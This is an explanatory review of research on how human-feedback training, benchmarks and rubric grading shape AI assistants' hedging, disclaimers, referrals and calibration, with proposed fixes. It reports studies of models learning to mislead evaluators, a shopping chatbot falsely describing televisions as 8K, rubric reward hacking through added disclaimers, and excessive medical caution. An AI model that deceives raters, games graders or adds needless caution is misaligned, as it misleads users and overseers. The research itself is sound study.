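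The probabilities inside a model are another kind of evidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's test of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model was well calibrated, meaning the probability it gave an option closely matched how often that option was right. Afterwards the match was worse. The formula may explain this, since multiplying by e^(r/β) with a small β pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1. But users don't see these probabilities, and a developer could in principle train a badly calibrated model to hedge.

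All of these models are old. The recent studies below compare finished models without testing their base versions, so they can show how current assistants behave but not what human feedback changed.

### A disputed experiment on misleading answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2025 conference paper by Wen and colleagues, seemed to show a worse effect than the loss of hedges. Training made models better at convincing human evaluators but not at the tasks themselves, which were answering questions about long stories and writing programs. Wen and colleagues presented their methods as standard practice, so readers took the result as a sign of what ordinary training does.

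Other researchers later examined the code and found that, on most of the story questions, the model had no way to find the right answer. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, less than an eighth of what the model could take as input. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories for the researchers and judged that most of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story at all. When the researchers repeated the original training, their models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

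They then reran one experiment, using a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They gave both models the full story, switched to newer models that could read longer texts, and had the assistant reason step by step. This time accuracy rose along with the reward. When they again left out part of the story in the new setup, accuracy dropped considerably, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer models or the step-by-step reasoning must therefore have made some difference too.

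Wen and colleagues stand by their claim. They say that cutting long texts is common in this kind of training, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long reference. The critics accept that rewarding human approval can create an incentive to mislead. In the programming experiment, the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. The critics did not repeat that experiment or the human evaluations, so those results are in doubt but not refuted.

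The dispute fits the earlier argument about raters who can't check answers. A reward model without access to the story can reward only how convincing an answer sounds, and training strengthens that preference. With access to the evidence, the reward model can score correct answers higher, and the same training can make the assistant more accurate.

### Disclaimers and referrals in medical answers

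If training removed every kind of caution, medical answers should contain fewer disclaimers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions to models released from 2022 to 2025, three times each. The share of answers with a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is an AI and not qualified to give medical advice, fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

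The decline is steep, but the group of models changed over time. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57% of its answers and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%, so the average depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. They say they can't determine which design changes caused the decline. In a related test on medical images, models that made more accurate diagnoses gave fewer disclaimers. Developers may have dropped the warnings partly because they trusted newer models more.

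A disclaimer also differs from a dull correct answer. "I am not a doctor" is a statement about the assistant, and a reply can include it while recommending an elaborate treatment. The study deliberately did not count referrals such as "I suggest you consult your physician", so its results don't show whether assistants stopped sending people to doctors.

A much larger audit suggests that they have not. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers from 41 models about 19 mental health cases. They wrote three versions of each case, with a clinician, a caregiver or the patient asking. An AI judge found advice to consult a professional in 85% of all answers, and in 95% of answers to caregivers and patients. In a validation sample, human coders, who were stricter about what counted, found such advice in 74% of answers, compared with the judge's 85%.

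Newer models did not refer patients less often. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a referral in 94% of its answers to patients, Claude Fable 5 in 99%, and three versions of GPT-5.6 in all of theirs. Mistral Small 4 had the lowest rate, 62%. If raters dislike referrals, that has not stopped current assistants from making them, at least on mental health.

But these referrals usually come with a full answer. Across all cases, models recommended an average of 11.8 interventions when asked an open question about what to do. In preference data, raters objected more to uncertainty that replaced an answer than to uncertainty that came with one, and a list of treatments ending in "see a professional" is consistent with that preference. The audit did not test whether a model would give only a referral when that was the best reply.

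The same audit found disclaimers in 11% of answers, with no clear pattern across model generations. Twenty-one models included one less than 2% of the time, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one 91% of the time. The 11% doesn't mean that disclaimers have returned since the 2025 study, because the two studies used different questions, which can change the rate a great deal. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers in 81% of its mental health answers in the 2025 study but in only 12% of its answers to patients in the audit.

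### Cases that need no treatment

Flathers and colleagues also included two cases in which the person probably needed no treatment, one of ordinary stress and one of grief three weeks after a spouse's death. These cases come close to testing whether the models advise waiting. When asked an open question, the models recommended an average of 1.6 interventions for stress and 5.0 for grief, far fewer than for the other cases. In a separate task, 29 of the models rated possible interventions from −3 to +3. For stress, they ranked doing nothing first, or tied for first, in 93% of ratings.

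The wording of the question changed the answers. When the user asked whether the model would recommend any apps for stress, 84% of answers suggested Headspace, a meditation app, compared with 6.5% of answers to the open question. The models usually suggested Headspace when asked about apps even though "no" was an acceptable reply and they rated using no digital tool higher (above 2.6) than Headspace (2.2).

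That looks like a preference for actionable answers, although the app would probably do little harm and the user had asked about apps. More serious treatments came with conditions. Models recommended deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder in 95% of answers to a question about procedures, despite rating it −1.8 as a first choice. But of the 408 answers to that question or the open one that mentioned the procedure, 382 reserved it for illness that had not responded to other treatment. A reader who skims such an answer may miss that condition.

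### A preference for inaction in moral dilemmas

Research on moral dilemmas also complicates the idea that training makes assistants favour action. People often judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by failing to act, which psychologists call omission bias. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias in language models with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do it unless the driver objects.

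The model must answer yes or no to whether the driver should intervene. A model that consistently supports putting the deer down should answer yes in the first version and no in the second. If it answers no both times, it has chosen inaction even though the deer lives in one version and dies in the other. Lee and colleagues count that as omission bias, and two yes answers as action bias.

Omission bias ranged from 6% of pairs for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Google's small open model Gemma 3 12B. All of the 13 models except Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 showed more omission bias than action bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, chose inaction twice in 18% of pairs and action twice in 0.5%. Lee and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Cheung and colleagues, which used 13 pairs and found a stronger omission bias in language models than in people.

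These results are evidence against a general preference for action, but they don't conflict with a preference for actionable advice. Omission bias concerns who becomes responsible for a harm when the moral choice is hard, while a preference for actionable advice concerns how much an answer gives the reader to do. An assistant could decline to tell the driver to intervene and still recommend a five-step regimen for a cold, because treating a cold doesn't raise the same worry about guilt. It could also give a long, confident plan for letting events take their course.

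In this test, inaction always corresponds to "no", so a model that tends to say no would appear to have omission bias. Lee and colleagues also selected scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed, and the average rate on these was about 30%, against 17% on the full set. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and the average rate fell when they could reason step by step. The researchers didn't examine how human feedback affects the bias, so it could come from any stage of training.

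### Causes other than human votes

Even if trained assistants rarely say "I don't know", raters may not be the main reason, because the text a model first learns from contains few such admissions. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested small models trained without human feedback. GPT-2 Medium, which learned from web text, expressed uncertainty in 4.0% of its replies to questions on familiar material and 3.7% on unfamiliar material. Japanese models trained on Wikipedia almost never did so. A model trained on classical Chinese texts expressed uncertainty more often on familiar material (8.3%) than on unfamiliar (3.5%), apparently because it had learned polite formulas such as "This foolish minister does not know".

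The study used few questions (30 for the English model), and its models are far weaker than current assistants. It still shows that a model can imitate hedging phrases without using them to signal uncertainty. The base models Zhou and colleagues tested hedged more often, but most of the prompts asked for wording about certainty.

Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical reason why this first stage also produces false answers. Suppose a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has learned the statistics of the text well should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. This holds even if the text contains no mistakes and includes some admissions of ignorance. The researchers also cite work in which training on human feedback reduced errors such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, so raters' votes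 can make answers more truthful as well as more assertive.

The example answers used in fine-tuning are another possible cause. If the people who write them have knowledge the model lacks, the model may learn to answer even without the knowledge it needs. Examples can also narrow a model's style before anyone compares two answers, as in the two model families that Nik Khah and Bahreini followed. The GPT-3 comparison is evidence against this explanation for hedges, which still outnumbered confident phrases after fine-tuning on examples.

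Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, may discourage admissions of ignorance more directly. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores lower than "I don't know", and it scores higher if it is right. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

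*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. A developer choosing between them by accuracy alone would pick o4-mini, despite its many more errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that such scores influence which training data, methods and finished models developers choose, so a benchmark can affect an assistant without being part of its training.

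The article also measures how overconfident recent models are. If a correct answer earns one point, a mistake loses L points and abstaining scores zero, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds L / (1 + L). When L is 3, that threshold is 75%. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more when the instructions set a higher threshold. But with penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points, each would have scored better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

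*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found even less response to such instructions. The 11 leading models it tested almost never abstained on school maths, medical exam questions or graduate-level science, even when the prompt stated the penalty for a mistake. The medical and science questions are a better test than the maths, because good models answer nearly all school maths questions correctly and so have little reason to abstain.

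Training on automatically checked answers creates a similar incentive without human votes. If a program scores both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance as zero, the model gains by guessing. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, reports that Kirichenko and colleagues found abstention 24% worse on average after fine-tuning for reasoning, though that average comes from only two pairs of models. Ravikumar also describes an experiment in which training on school maths alone made a model more likely to try to use software tools it didn't have. Developers now use this kind of training widely, so a reluctance to abstain in current models is weak evidence about raters.

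Benchmarks and automatic checks are less likely to explain the other kinds of penalty. Their questions almost always have a definite answer, so they reward guessing over "I don't know" but rarely test advice to rest, see a doctor or follow a five-step plan. If assistants neglect that kind of advice, human ratings, AI judges and the developer's own examples are more likely causes.

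## Collecting ratings that give dull correct answers a fair chance

Raters usually judge a clarifying question when it looks worst, before it has led to an answer. "That depends; which tablets are you taking?" seems less complete than "Yes, go ahead." Developers could ask raters to judge later. They could also give raters written criteria, help them check facts, or change the rating form and the pay. Researchers have tested several of these changes, but mostly on problems that only resemble the penalty for dull answers.

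### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, propose adding a conversation turn before raters compare responses. When an assistant asks a clarifying question, the rater replies and reads the final answer before comparing it with a direct answer. Several raters who interpret the same prompt differently do this, and the response that satisfies the most raters wins. A tie goes to the direct answer, to discourage pointless questions.

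Suppose ten people ask whether they can add a cold remedy that contains paracetamol, and three already take paracetamol tablets. "Yes, go ahead" is right for seven people, but the clarifying question leads to the right advice for all ten, so it wins. If none of the ten took anything that clashed with the remedy, the two responses would tie, and the direct answer wins ties. The rule doesn't account for how much is at stake. A question that helps one person in ten beats a direct answer even if it wastes a turn for the other nine, which makes sense for a drug interaction but less so for a recipe.

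The researchers tested the idea on 1,960 factual questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous, with simulated users instead of human raters. They trained three small open models and scored each from 0 to 100 on how well its final answers matched the reference answers.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks first, trained on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
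| The same, plus scores from an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| The same, plus preferences based on the final answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The ordinary reward model, trained on single-turn preferences, clearly helped only Llama 2. Preferences based on the final answer improved all three models by at least five points. Some of that advantage may come from the reference answers, which the researchers used to set these preferences but did not give to the ordinary reward model.

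The simulated users also knew the answer they were looking for, so their replies could contain hints that a real user asking for a fact couldn't give. The researchers discarded replies that gave the answer away outright, but subtler hints could remain, and Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions that weren't ambiguous.

A version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask a clarifying question agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% for random choices. The method seems better at teaching models what to ask than when to ask. Human raters would also have to write a reply and read another answer. It is still the most direct test of a remedy here, since it concerns one of the five kinds of dull answer.

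### Showing raters the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) delay the rating until the rater has seen a simulated outcome. In their main experiment, a chatbot advises shoppers and can see product details that they can't. A shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution asks about the options, decides whether to buy one, and rates the chatbot. In the hindsight version, the shopper learns before rating the chatbot whether the purchase met the requirement.

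During training, another language model played the shoppers and gave the ratings. When it rated immediately, satisfaction rose while the actual value of the purchases fell. In one example, a shopper wanted an 8K television, and the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely described two televisions as 8K. The chatbot trained with hindsight gave the dull but correct answer that none of the options had 8K.

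The researchers then tested both chatbots on 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before learning the outcome, so an ordinary vote would hardly have distinguished them. But people who bought nothing received no further information, so they gave no extra credit to the advice that had kept them from a bad purchase.

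"Rest and wait" would have the same problem, because a rater who saw one simulated patient recover after the five-step cold regimen might think the garlic worked. But unlike real life, a simulation could also show the rater what happened to people who waited.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can contain mistakes and still remove the incentive to exaggerate, because its outcomes don't depend on what the assistant promised. But it could still reward false medical advice. A simulation built on the assumption that garlic cures colds would consistently favour answers that recommend garlic. Developers can simulate shopping outcomes from a table of product features, but for health advice they would need trial results or official guidance for each condition, which would make the method much more expensive.

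### Criteria written by physicians

Another approach is to replace the general question "Which answer is better?" with a list of specific ones. HealthBench, a test of finished models that OpenAI released in 2025, does this for medical conversations. Its 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to a comparison in *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026). Each criterion adds or subtracts points, and an AI grader decides whether an answer meets it. Developers can use similar lists to train models.

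*Health-SCORE* (2026) lists emergency referrals, context seeking and responding under uncertainty among the themes of HealthBench. These closely match three kinds of dull answer: "see a doctor", "which tablets?" and "I don't know". Physicians decided which conversations called for urgent care. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports 139 emergencies, 134 non-emergencies and 180 cases that depended on further facts. In the last group, an answer can either ask for the missing facts or explain which circumstances would require emergency care.

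Such a mix makes it possible to reward referrals only when they are appropriate. Suppose an assistant sends everybody to hospital and earns one point for each correct referral. If there is no penalty for needless referrals, it gets all 139 available points. If it loses a point for each needless referral, it gets only five, leaving aside the cases that depend on further facts.

Physicians also sorted many of the prompts into three groups: those with no uncertainty, those with uncertainty that more information could resolve, and those with uncertainty that medicine can't resolve. "Can I add this remedy?" belongs in the second group and "Which day will I be well?" in the third. With these labels, a grader can give credit for hedges only when the question warrants them.

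*ClinConsensus*, a Chinese test from Alibaba, is more explicit about needless caution. Its physicians wrote 30 specific criteria for each case, drawing on a bank of 73 general ones. The table below applies five of the general criteria, in shortened form, to answers about an ordinary three-day cold. The verdicts are illustrative.

| Criterion | "Rest, drink plenty and wait" | Five-step regimen | "Please consult a doctor" |
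|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends medical care only with good reason | Yes | Yes | No |
| Doesn't replace substance with a generic disclaimer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoids unproven remedies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Doesn't present a probable outcome as certain | Yes | No | Yes |
| Says when self-care is no longer enough | No | No | No |

The dull correct answer meets four of the five criteria, and each of the other answers meets two. It would meet all five if it also said to see a GP about a high temperature that lasts more than three days. In this case, rating by the criteria would rank the dull answer first and show how to improve it.

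Referrals also need to be useful. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of online consultations, has a separate label for answers that tell a patient to see a doctor but don't specify what kind. When a patient needs to be seen in person, it counts "if it doesn't get better, then go" as no referral.

Good criteria are expensive to write. For *ClinConsensus*, physicians spent about 8 to 16 hours writing each case, and others spent two to four hours reviewing it. The 2,500 cases cost roughly 1.6 million yuan to produce, or about 640 yuan each. An AI model can draft criteria more cheaply, but revision by physicians still seems to help. In *ClinAlign* (2026), training on physician-revised criteria produced higher scores on six of the seven reported measures than training on the automatic drafts.

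### How far physicians agree

Criteria are useful only if experts apply them in roughly the same way. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

That sounds better than it is, because physicians said "yes" 77% of the time. Two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35%, of cases. Corrected for chance, the physicians' agreement would be about 0.36, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary raters behind HelpSteer2. The tasks differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but expertise and written criteria clearly don't remove disagreement.

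Agreement also varies with the kind of dull answer. Physicians disagreed in 30.0% of cases on context seeking, 25.8% on emergency referrals and 19.2% on hedging. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases when a prompt lacked information, compared with 13.4% when the only uncertainty was in medicine itself and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. They should therefore rate answers like "Nobody can name the day" fairly consistently, but agree much less on whether an assistant should have asked "Which tablets?"

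Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would do little to reduce disagreement, since the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Supplying missing details in the test cases might help more, though missing information explained only a small part of the disagreement. Nearly all cases had just two graders, so most disagreements had no majority to settle them.

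These figures cover only whether an answer meets a criterion, and physicians can also disagree about which criteria matter. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians wrote separate lists of criteria for the same AI-written medical notes. In the later experiments, the typical agreement between the lists' rankings of the notes was 0.38 to 0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1. If there were no ties, this would mean that two clinicians' lists put about 70% of pairs of notes in the same order.

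High reported agreement can also mean very little. Reviewers of *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, agreed on 93.7% of criteria, but their agreement beyond chance was close to zero. Another physician had already selected and edited the criteria, so the reviewers rejected almost none of them.

AI graders also disagree with one another and with physicians. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), three leading models graded the same answers differently even when they applied the same criteria. In *MedRealMM* (2026), physicians seemed more willing than AI graders to give credit for an answer's merits. The main AI grader for *ClinConsensus* was also stricter than physicians, marking 37% of criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51% and 54%. A strict grader could give especially low scores to short answers that leave sensible advice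 implicit.

### When criteria reward too much caution

Long lists of criteria can put dull answers at a disadvantage, even when physicians write the answers. In *ClinConsensus*, physicians answered 285 of the cases themselves, and other physicians found that these answers met only 34% of the criteria. Physicians also judged AI answers to a different set of cases and found that those met just over half. The results aren't directly comparable because the cases differ, but the lists seem to favour thoroughness. A doctor who writes "rest and wait" may be right and still miss most of the 30 criteria.

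Generic points are often the easiest to earn. The 11 AI models in the main *ClinConsensus* test met 60% of the recurring criteria on communication, disclaimers and safety, but only 39% of the case-specific criteria. HealthBench adds up all the points, so generic ones can make up for missing substance. *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria. Only about 1% of the answers that passed this threshold had no case-specific content.

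*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines what happens when models train on such lists. Most of the points in the collections it analyses reward an answer for including something, and an assistant can satisfy some safety criteria by adding a standard disclaimer. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of these inclusion criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share they met of criteria about things to avoid fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims, although the analysis can't show that the criteria caused this. An answer that gives a cold regimen and ends with a disclaimer could score well on such a list.

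One response is to penalize length. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor to HealthBench for conversations with clinicians, does this, according to the slides in OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). The penalty should help an answer like "rest and wait", but it could hurt a referral that needs a sentence to explain when and where to go.

Experts may also share some of the tastes a developer hopes to correct. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which physicians preferred AI answers to other clinicians' answers on most measures. They also quote HealthBench's developers, who name differences in risk tolerance as one cause of physicians' disagreements. A panel of unusually cautious physicians could teach an assistant to tell people with ordinary colds to see a doctor.

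Medical assistants sometimes recommend too little care and sometimes too much. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care. According to *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to recommend excessive care more often. Rewarding caution in general would therefore probably reduce missed emergencies but increase excessive care. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reports that even strong models change their recommendations when a patient's wording differs in medically irrelevant ways.

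*The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025), a position paper, argues that over-cautious health answers are dangerous for people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and that an assistant can reassure them when the facts justify it without putting anyone else at risk. To encourage such reassurance, developers would need to include minor complaints among their cases and deduct points for unnecessary alarm.

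### Helping raters check the facts

Raters who can check an answer have less reason to rely on how confident it sounds. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested several ways to help raters check answers. Raters and an AI system that could search the web judged whether individual sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Overall, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences about which it was least confident, so the researchers concentrated on those.

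A list of search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, helped raters most. When the AI's verdict was correct, this evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, raters were right 64.0% of the time with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict produced larger gains when the AI was right, raising raters' accuracy to about 85%, but made raters significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong. The two effects largely cancelled out. Showing raters two AI arguments for opposite verdicts made no clear difference in either case.

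The benefit of evidence faded with practice. In a later round, unassisted raters were right 82.7% of the time across the full set of sentences, and seeing evidence no longer helped raters on the difficult ones. Seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate overall. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether the help still works.

AI critics, which point out flaws in an answer, have produced mixed results. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which OpenAI's CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but human-AI teams did not beat the AI alone. They also cite evidence that raters rely less on AI advice if they have to make an initial decision before seeing it.

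Checking takes considerable time. In the first experiment, unassisted raters completed about 25 sentences an hour. At that pace, a ten-sentence answer would take 24 minutes to check. A dull answer with few claims would be quicker to verify than the cold regimen, for which a rater would have to look up vitamin C, echinacea and garlic separately.

The experiments measured accuracy on factual sentences, not preferences between answers. A rater could learn from the evidence that garlic has little support and still find "rest and wait" disappointing. Checking should therefore reduce the strong form of the penalty more than the weak one.

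### Changing the form, the raters and the pay

A single vote doesn't show whether "rest and wait" lost because the rater doubted it or because it was boring. Separate scores for correctness and appeal could, but one impression may determine both, as with the crowdworkers who rated irrelevant texts as less factual. Having different people judge correctness and appeal would be safer. A pharmacist could first remove the incorrect answers, and ordinary users could then choose among the rest. A lively wrong answer could then beat a dull correct one only if the pharmacist missed the error, although users could still favour a lively correct answer over a dull one.

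The form could also define its terms. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend improving the question when raters interpret it differently, instead of treating their disagreement as a difference in taste. If the form asked separately whether an answer is informative, supportive and actionable, a rater could give "rest and wait" a low score for being actionable without also calling it unhelpful.

An "unsure" option would let raters admit that they can't judge an answer. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. The form in the Google DeepMind experiments had a similar option, but the researchers asked raters to try not to use it and counted it as an incorrect answer. Those rules are reasonable when measuring accuracy, but when collecting preferences they would push raters towards guessing.

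A developer could send the "unsure" pairs to experts instead of discarding them. If an expert's comparison costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, sending one pair in ten to an expert doubles the total cost, while using experts for every pair multiplies it by ten. However, raters flag only the answers they doubt. In the 2026 screenshot experiment, people could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so many might have seen no reason to choose "unsure".

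Employers can also encourage checking by paying raters for their time. In the earlier example, a bonus large enough to make raters check the tablets would cost the employer an average of about $2.10 per comparison. Paying the rater $1 for the four minutes of checking would be cheaper, but a rater could take the money and guess. Asking for a link to the source and the sentence that settled the question would at least make guessing more work.

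The choice of hidden tests matters too. In the earlier example, a rater who always picked the confident answer did well because few questions lacked a certain answer. If half of the test pairs came from questions without a certain answer, that rater would be right only about 45% of the time, and the employer would notice. With enough dull correct answers in the test set, raters would learn that confidence is an unreliable guide.

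These changes to the form and the pay are plausible, but none of the experiments described here tested them on dull correct answers.

### Making sure the dull answer is there

Raters can't choose a good dull answer if the assistant never writes one. Developers usually take both of the answers that raters compare from their own models, which may already have learned to avoid dullness. If a trained model gives the dull answer 6% of the time and writes two answers independently, the chance that exactly one is dull is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or about 11%. A model that gave dull and lively answers equally often would produce such a pair 50% of the time. So each round of training can leave raters with fewer chances to correct the previous one.

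Developers can avoid this by building the pairs deliberately. Zhang, Knox and Choi did so for clarifying questions by generating six questions and one direct answer for each prompt. For other kinds of dull answer, an expert could write the correct advice, and an editor could supply a livelier version and a lively wrong answer for comparison. This would mainly take up the expert's time, but a few hundred pairs would be enough to detect a win rate of 43%.

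## Correcting the labels and the reward

New ratings take time and money to collect, and developers already have many old ones. Developers can also leave the rating process unchanged and make corrections afterward by changing labels, adding artificial pairs of answers, editing the reward model or scoring answers by a different rule. Researchers have tried all four methods, but they have tested only the last two on hedges or admissions of ignorance.

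### Flipping votes

Arena voters strongly dislike refusals, even correct ones. Movva and colleagues corrected some of these votes using a feature, found by their software, that takes large values when one answer refuses a request and the other supplies something unsafe. They swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of the pairs with the largest values, then trained a small reward model on the relabeled data.

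On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where random choices would be right 25% of the time, a reward model trained on the original votes was right 8.9% of the time. It had evidently learned to pick unsafe answers. With 1,000 votes flipped, accuracy rose to 46.2%, while accuracy on everything else, including maths and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error. The model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, so the flipping mostly undid the preference for unsafe answers.

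Flipping votes also changed Arena's rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the Elo scale, a gain of that size raises a model's expected win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 66%. The scores of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points.

The method worked without anyone checking each pair because large values of the feature nearly always pointed to the same mistake. Hedges can't be corrected this way because the right label for the same wording can depend on the facts. "I'm not sure, but perhaps Saturday" should beat "By Saturday" when someone asks which day a cold will end, but "I'm not sure, but perhaps Paris" should lose to "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France. Similarly, "See a doctor" is right on the fourth day of a high temperature but wrong on the third day of an ordinary cold.

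Relabelling helps only if the checker makes fewer mistakes than the raters did. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 pairs in which the hedged answer lost, and the raters were wrong about 300 of them. Flipping every label would fix those 300 but make the other 700 wrong. If an expert checks each pair and is right 90% of the time, 100 labels will be wrong, including 30 rater errors the expert missed and 70 correct labels the expert changed. A checker who is right 70% of the time would leave 300 wrong labels, as many as before.

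Referrals might take less work to relabel than hedges, because one expert judgement can cover many pairs. If physicians have marked a case as an emergency, a developer could flip every vote for home treatment over urgent referral in that case. Movva and colleagues tried flipping labels only on refusals.

### Adding counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues left the old labels alone and added new pairs that contradict a bias. Their procedure for jargon, for example, was as follows:

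1. Find pairs in the training data in which neither answer contains jargon.
2. Have GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to add some.
3. Record a new pair in which the original winner beats the rewritten loser.
4. Mix in ordinary votes from Arena, to keep the data from becoming too artificial, and train the reward model further on the whole set.

The procedure requires no fact-checking, because adding jargon to the worse answer shouldn't make it the better one. It does assume that the original vote was right.

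Across the five biases studied, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. But GPT-4o wrote the jargon in both the training and test pairs, so the models may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's jargon.

For the other two biases, disagreement rose, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. The reward models had not favored either feature more than people did, but training on the new pairs lowered the scores they gave to both.

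The procedure would be easy to adapt to hedges. A developer could make losing answers sound more confident or add "I'm not sure, but" to winning answers, without changing which answer wins. Either change would teach a reward model not to choose answers by their tone. Too many such pairs, though, could teach it to prefer "possibly Paris" to "Paris". To know when to stop, the developer would need a separate set of questions with established answers, some deserving a hedge and some not.

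### Subtracting the hedge from a reward model

A reward model turns a conversation into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and computes a score from it. Fein and colleagues looked for the part of the hidden state that represents hedging and removed it before the model computed the score.

They took hedged and direct versions of the same answers, worded as in their audit. They averaged the hidden states for each wording and subtracted one average from the other:

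p = (average h of hedged answers − average h of direct answers), rescaled to length 1

The result, p, is a direction in the space of hidden states. For any new answer with hidden state h, they then measured how far h extends in that direction and took that part away:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Here p · h is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and α sets the strength of the correction. When α is 1, the correction removes everything in h that lies in the direction p. For example, if h is (2, 1) and p is (0.6, 0.8), then p · h is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and subtracting 2p from h leaves (0.8, −0.6). A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, so removing one direction leaves nearly everything else in place.

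The method takes little data. Fein and colleagues used 500 questions from most of their question sets to find the direction, and tested the method on the rest. The table gives simple averages over the four sets.

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong one (five models) | 44% | 66% |
| Direct correct answer beats hedged correct one, where the model had ranked right above wrong (four newer models) | 97% | 67% |
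| The same, where the model had ranked wrong above right (four newer models) | 88% | 40% |

After the edit, a hedged correct answer did about as well against a wrong one as it would have without the hedge. The other two rows are even more encouraging, because the newer models now tended to prefer direct answers when they could identify the correct one and hedged answers when they couldn't. The edit seems to have removed a general bias against hedging and left a more sensible preference.

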